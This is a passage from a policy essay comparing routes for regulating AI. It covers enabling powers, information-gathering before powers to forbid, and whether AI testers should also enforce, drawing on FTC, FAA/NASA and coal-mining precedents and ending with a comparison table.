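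Dunne's committee proposed that ministers publish a draft plan at least three months before the vote, so that other committees could examine it, and that the Commons then debate it for a full day. Rishi Sunak's government agreed in March 2024. A similar condition would answer much of the objection to an AI clause. Parliament could also list the purposes for which ministers may use the power and make it expire unless they renew it. These safeguards would add months, a reasonable delay when nothing urgent has happened. For emergencies, the act could let ministers make temporary regulations and seek approval afterwards.

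Ministers can also leave an enabling power unused, as they had done by October 2026 with the AI provisions of the Crime and Policing Act. A deadline for the first regulations would make that harder.

### Information before the power to forbid

A legislature unwilling to let an agency forbid anything may still let it require information. California's SB 53 takes this approach to frontier AI developers. The hope is that the information will either show that further power is unnecessary or give lawmakers the evidence to grant it.

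The early FTC is a precedent because it could require companies to file reports even on matters where it could not give orders. In an anniversary notice, the FTC says that its long investigation of electricity and gas companies contributed to several laws of the 1930s, including the Securities Act of 1933 and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which let another agency break up sprawling utility groups. The stock market crash of 1929 and the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility companies in 1932 had ruined many investors by then, so the investigation probably did more to shape the content of the laws than to get them passed.

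Information can also lead to a law that restricts the agency. In 1964, after a staff report on cigarette advertising, the FTC issued a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress responded the next year by requiring a milder warning on packets alone and barring the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969.

This route's main weakness is that it can stop halfway. It stalled for 11 years in American coal mining, where federal inspectors could enter a dangerous mine but not order miners out. An AI agency could spend just as long collecting reports of incidents it had no power to prevent. The House bill to put CAISI into law would make the second stage even harder to reach, because it would bar regulators from using information against the developers who gave it to the center. A better design would let the agency use the information and require the legislature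 to vote on further powers by a fixed date. The spaceflight extensions suggest that legislators might vote for delay, but they would at least have to do so publicly.

### Whether one body should test and enforce

All of these routes leave open whether the people who test AI models should also give orders. The strongest practical reason to combine the jobs is that few people can do either. Two agencies would compete for the same specialists, and the one that lost might issue orders about tests it did not understand. A combined body could also act as soon as it found a dangerous capability, without first convincing another agency. China's internet regulator learned much of what it knows about AI by reviewing test results, and the EU's AI Office includes both safety and compliance teams.

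The first argument for separating advice from enforcement is that people are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report safety problems and mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing names from them. It has since received well over a million. AI developers currently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and they might be less willing to do so if the same officials could fine them for what they found. Separation probably matters less for recruitment, because a regulator could match the British institute's pay and access to models.

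Another argument for separation is that an agency which has approved a model has a reason to overlook evidence that the approval was a mistake. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it could criticise the FAA freely after the Alaska Airlines accident. The Congressional Research Service reports unease in Congress about the FAA having to both promote and regulate the commercial space industry.

The Commons committee's proposal for a separate British regulator would keep both jobs in the public sector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests leaving the testing to private auditors instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them to developers, so that companies could not pick a lenient one. Companies that opted in would pay for it through fees. The proposal also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions,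 including one that arose from President Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. If a president can replace the heads of a regulator at will, putting the only expert testers inside it is riskier than it was in 1914. But a president hostile to regulation could also put pressure on the clearinghouse, and a voluntary system may miss the companies that most need an audit.

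Whether the tester should also be the enforcer depends largely on how it gets access. Where companies can refuse, as in Britain, separating the roles protects the cooperation that testing relies on. Where the law compels access, as in the EU, the tester has less to lose by also enforcing, although a legal order can more easily obtain a model and its documents than get the engineers who built it to speak frankly. If the bodies are separate, the tester should be required to tell the regulator promptly when a result crosses an agreed threshold, and companies should know the threshold before they hand anything over.

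### The routes compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the precedents. "Political cost" means the resistance a government should expect when it first creates the arrangement.

| Route | Political cost | Speed of activation | Dependence on a prior disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate first, regulate later | Low at first, high when powers are added | Slow: 11 years for the FTC | Moderate |
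| Duty to respond | Low; higher with a binding target | Fast for a reply, slow for results | Low |
| Conditions on money | Low | Fast: the next grant or contract | Low |
| Trigger: death or injury | Low | Slow: the harm comes first, then the rule | Complete |
| Trigger: near miss | Low to moderate | Fast if companies must report and a rule is ready | Low |
| Trigger: measured capability | Moderate | Fast if the test and the rule are ready | None |
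| Enabling powers | Moderate | Months, or never if ministers do not act | Low to moderate |
| Information before the power to forbid | Moderate | Fast for reports, slow for further powers | Low for reports, often high for further powers |
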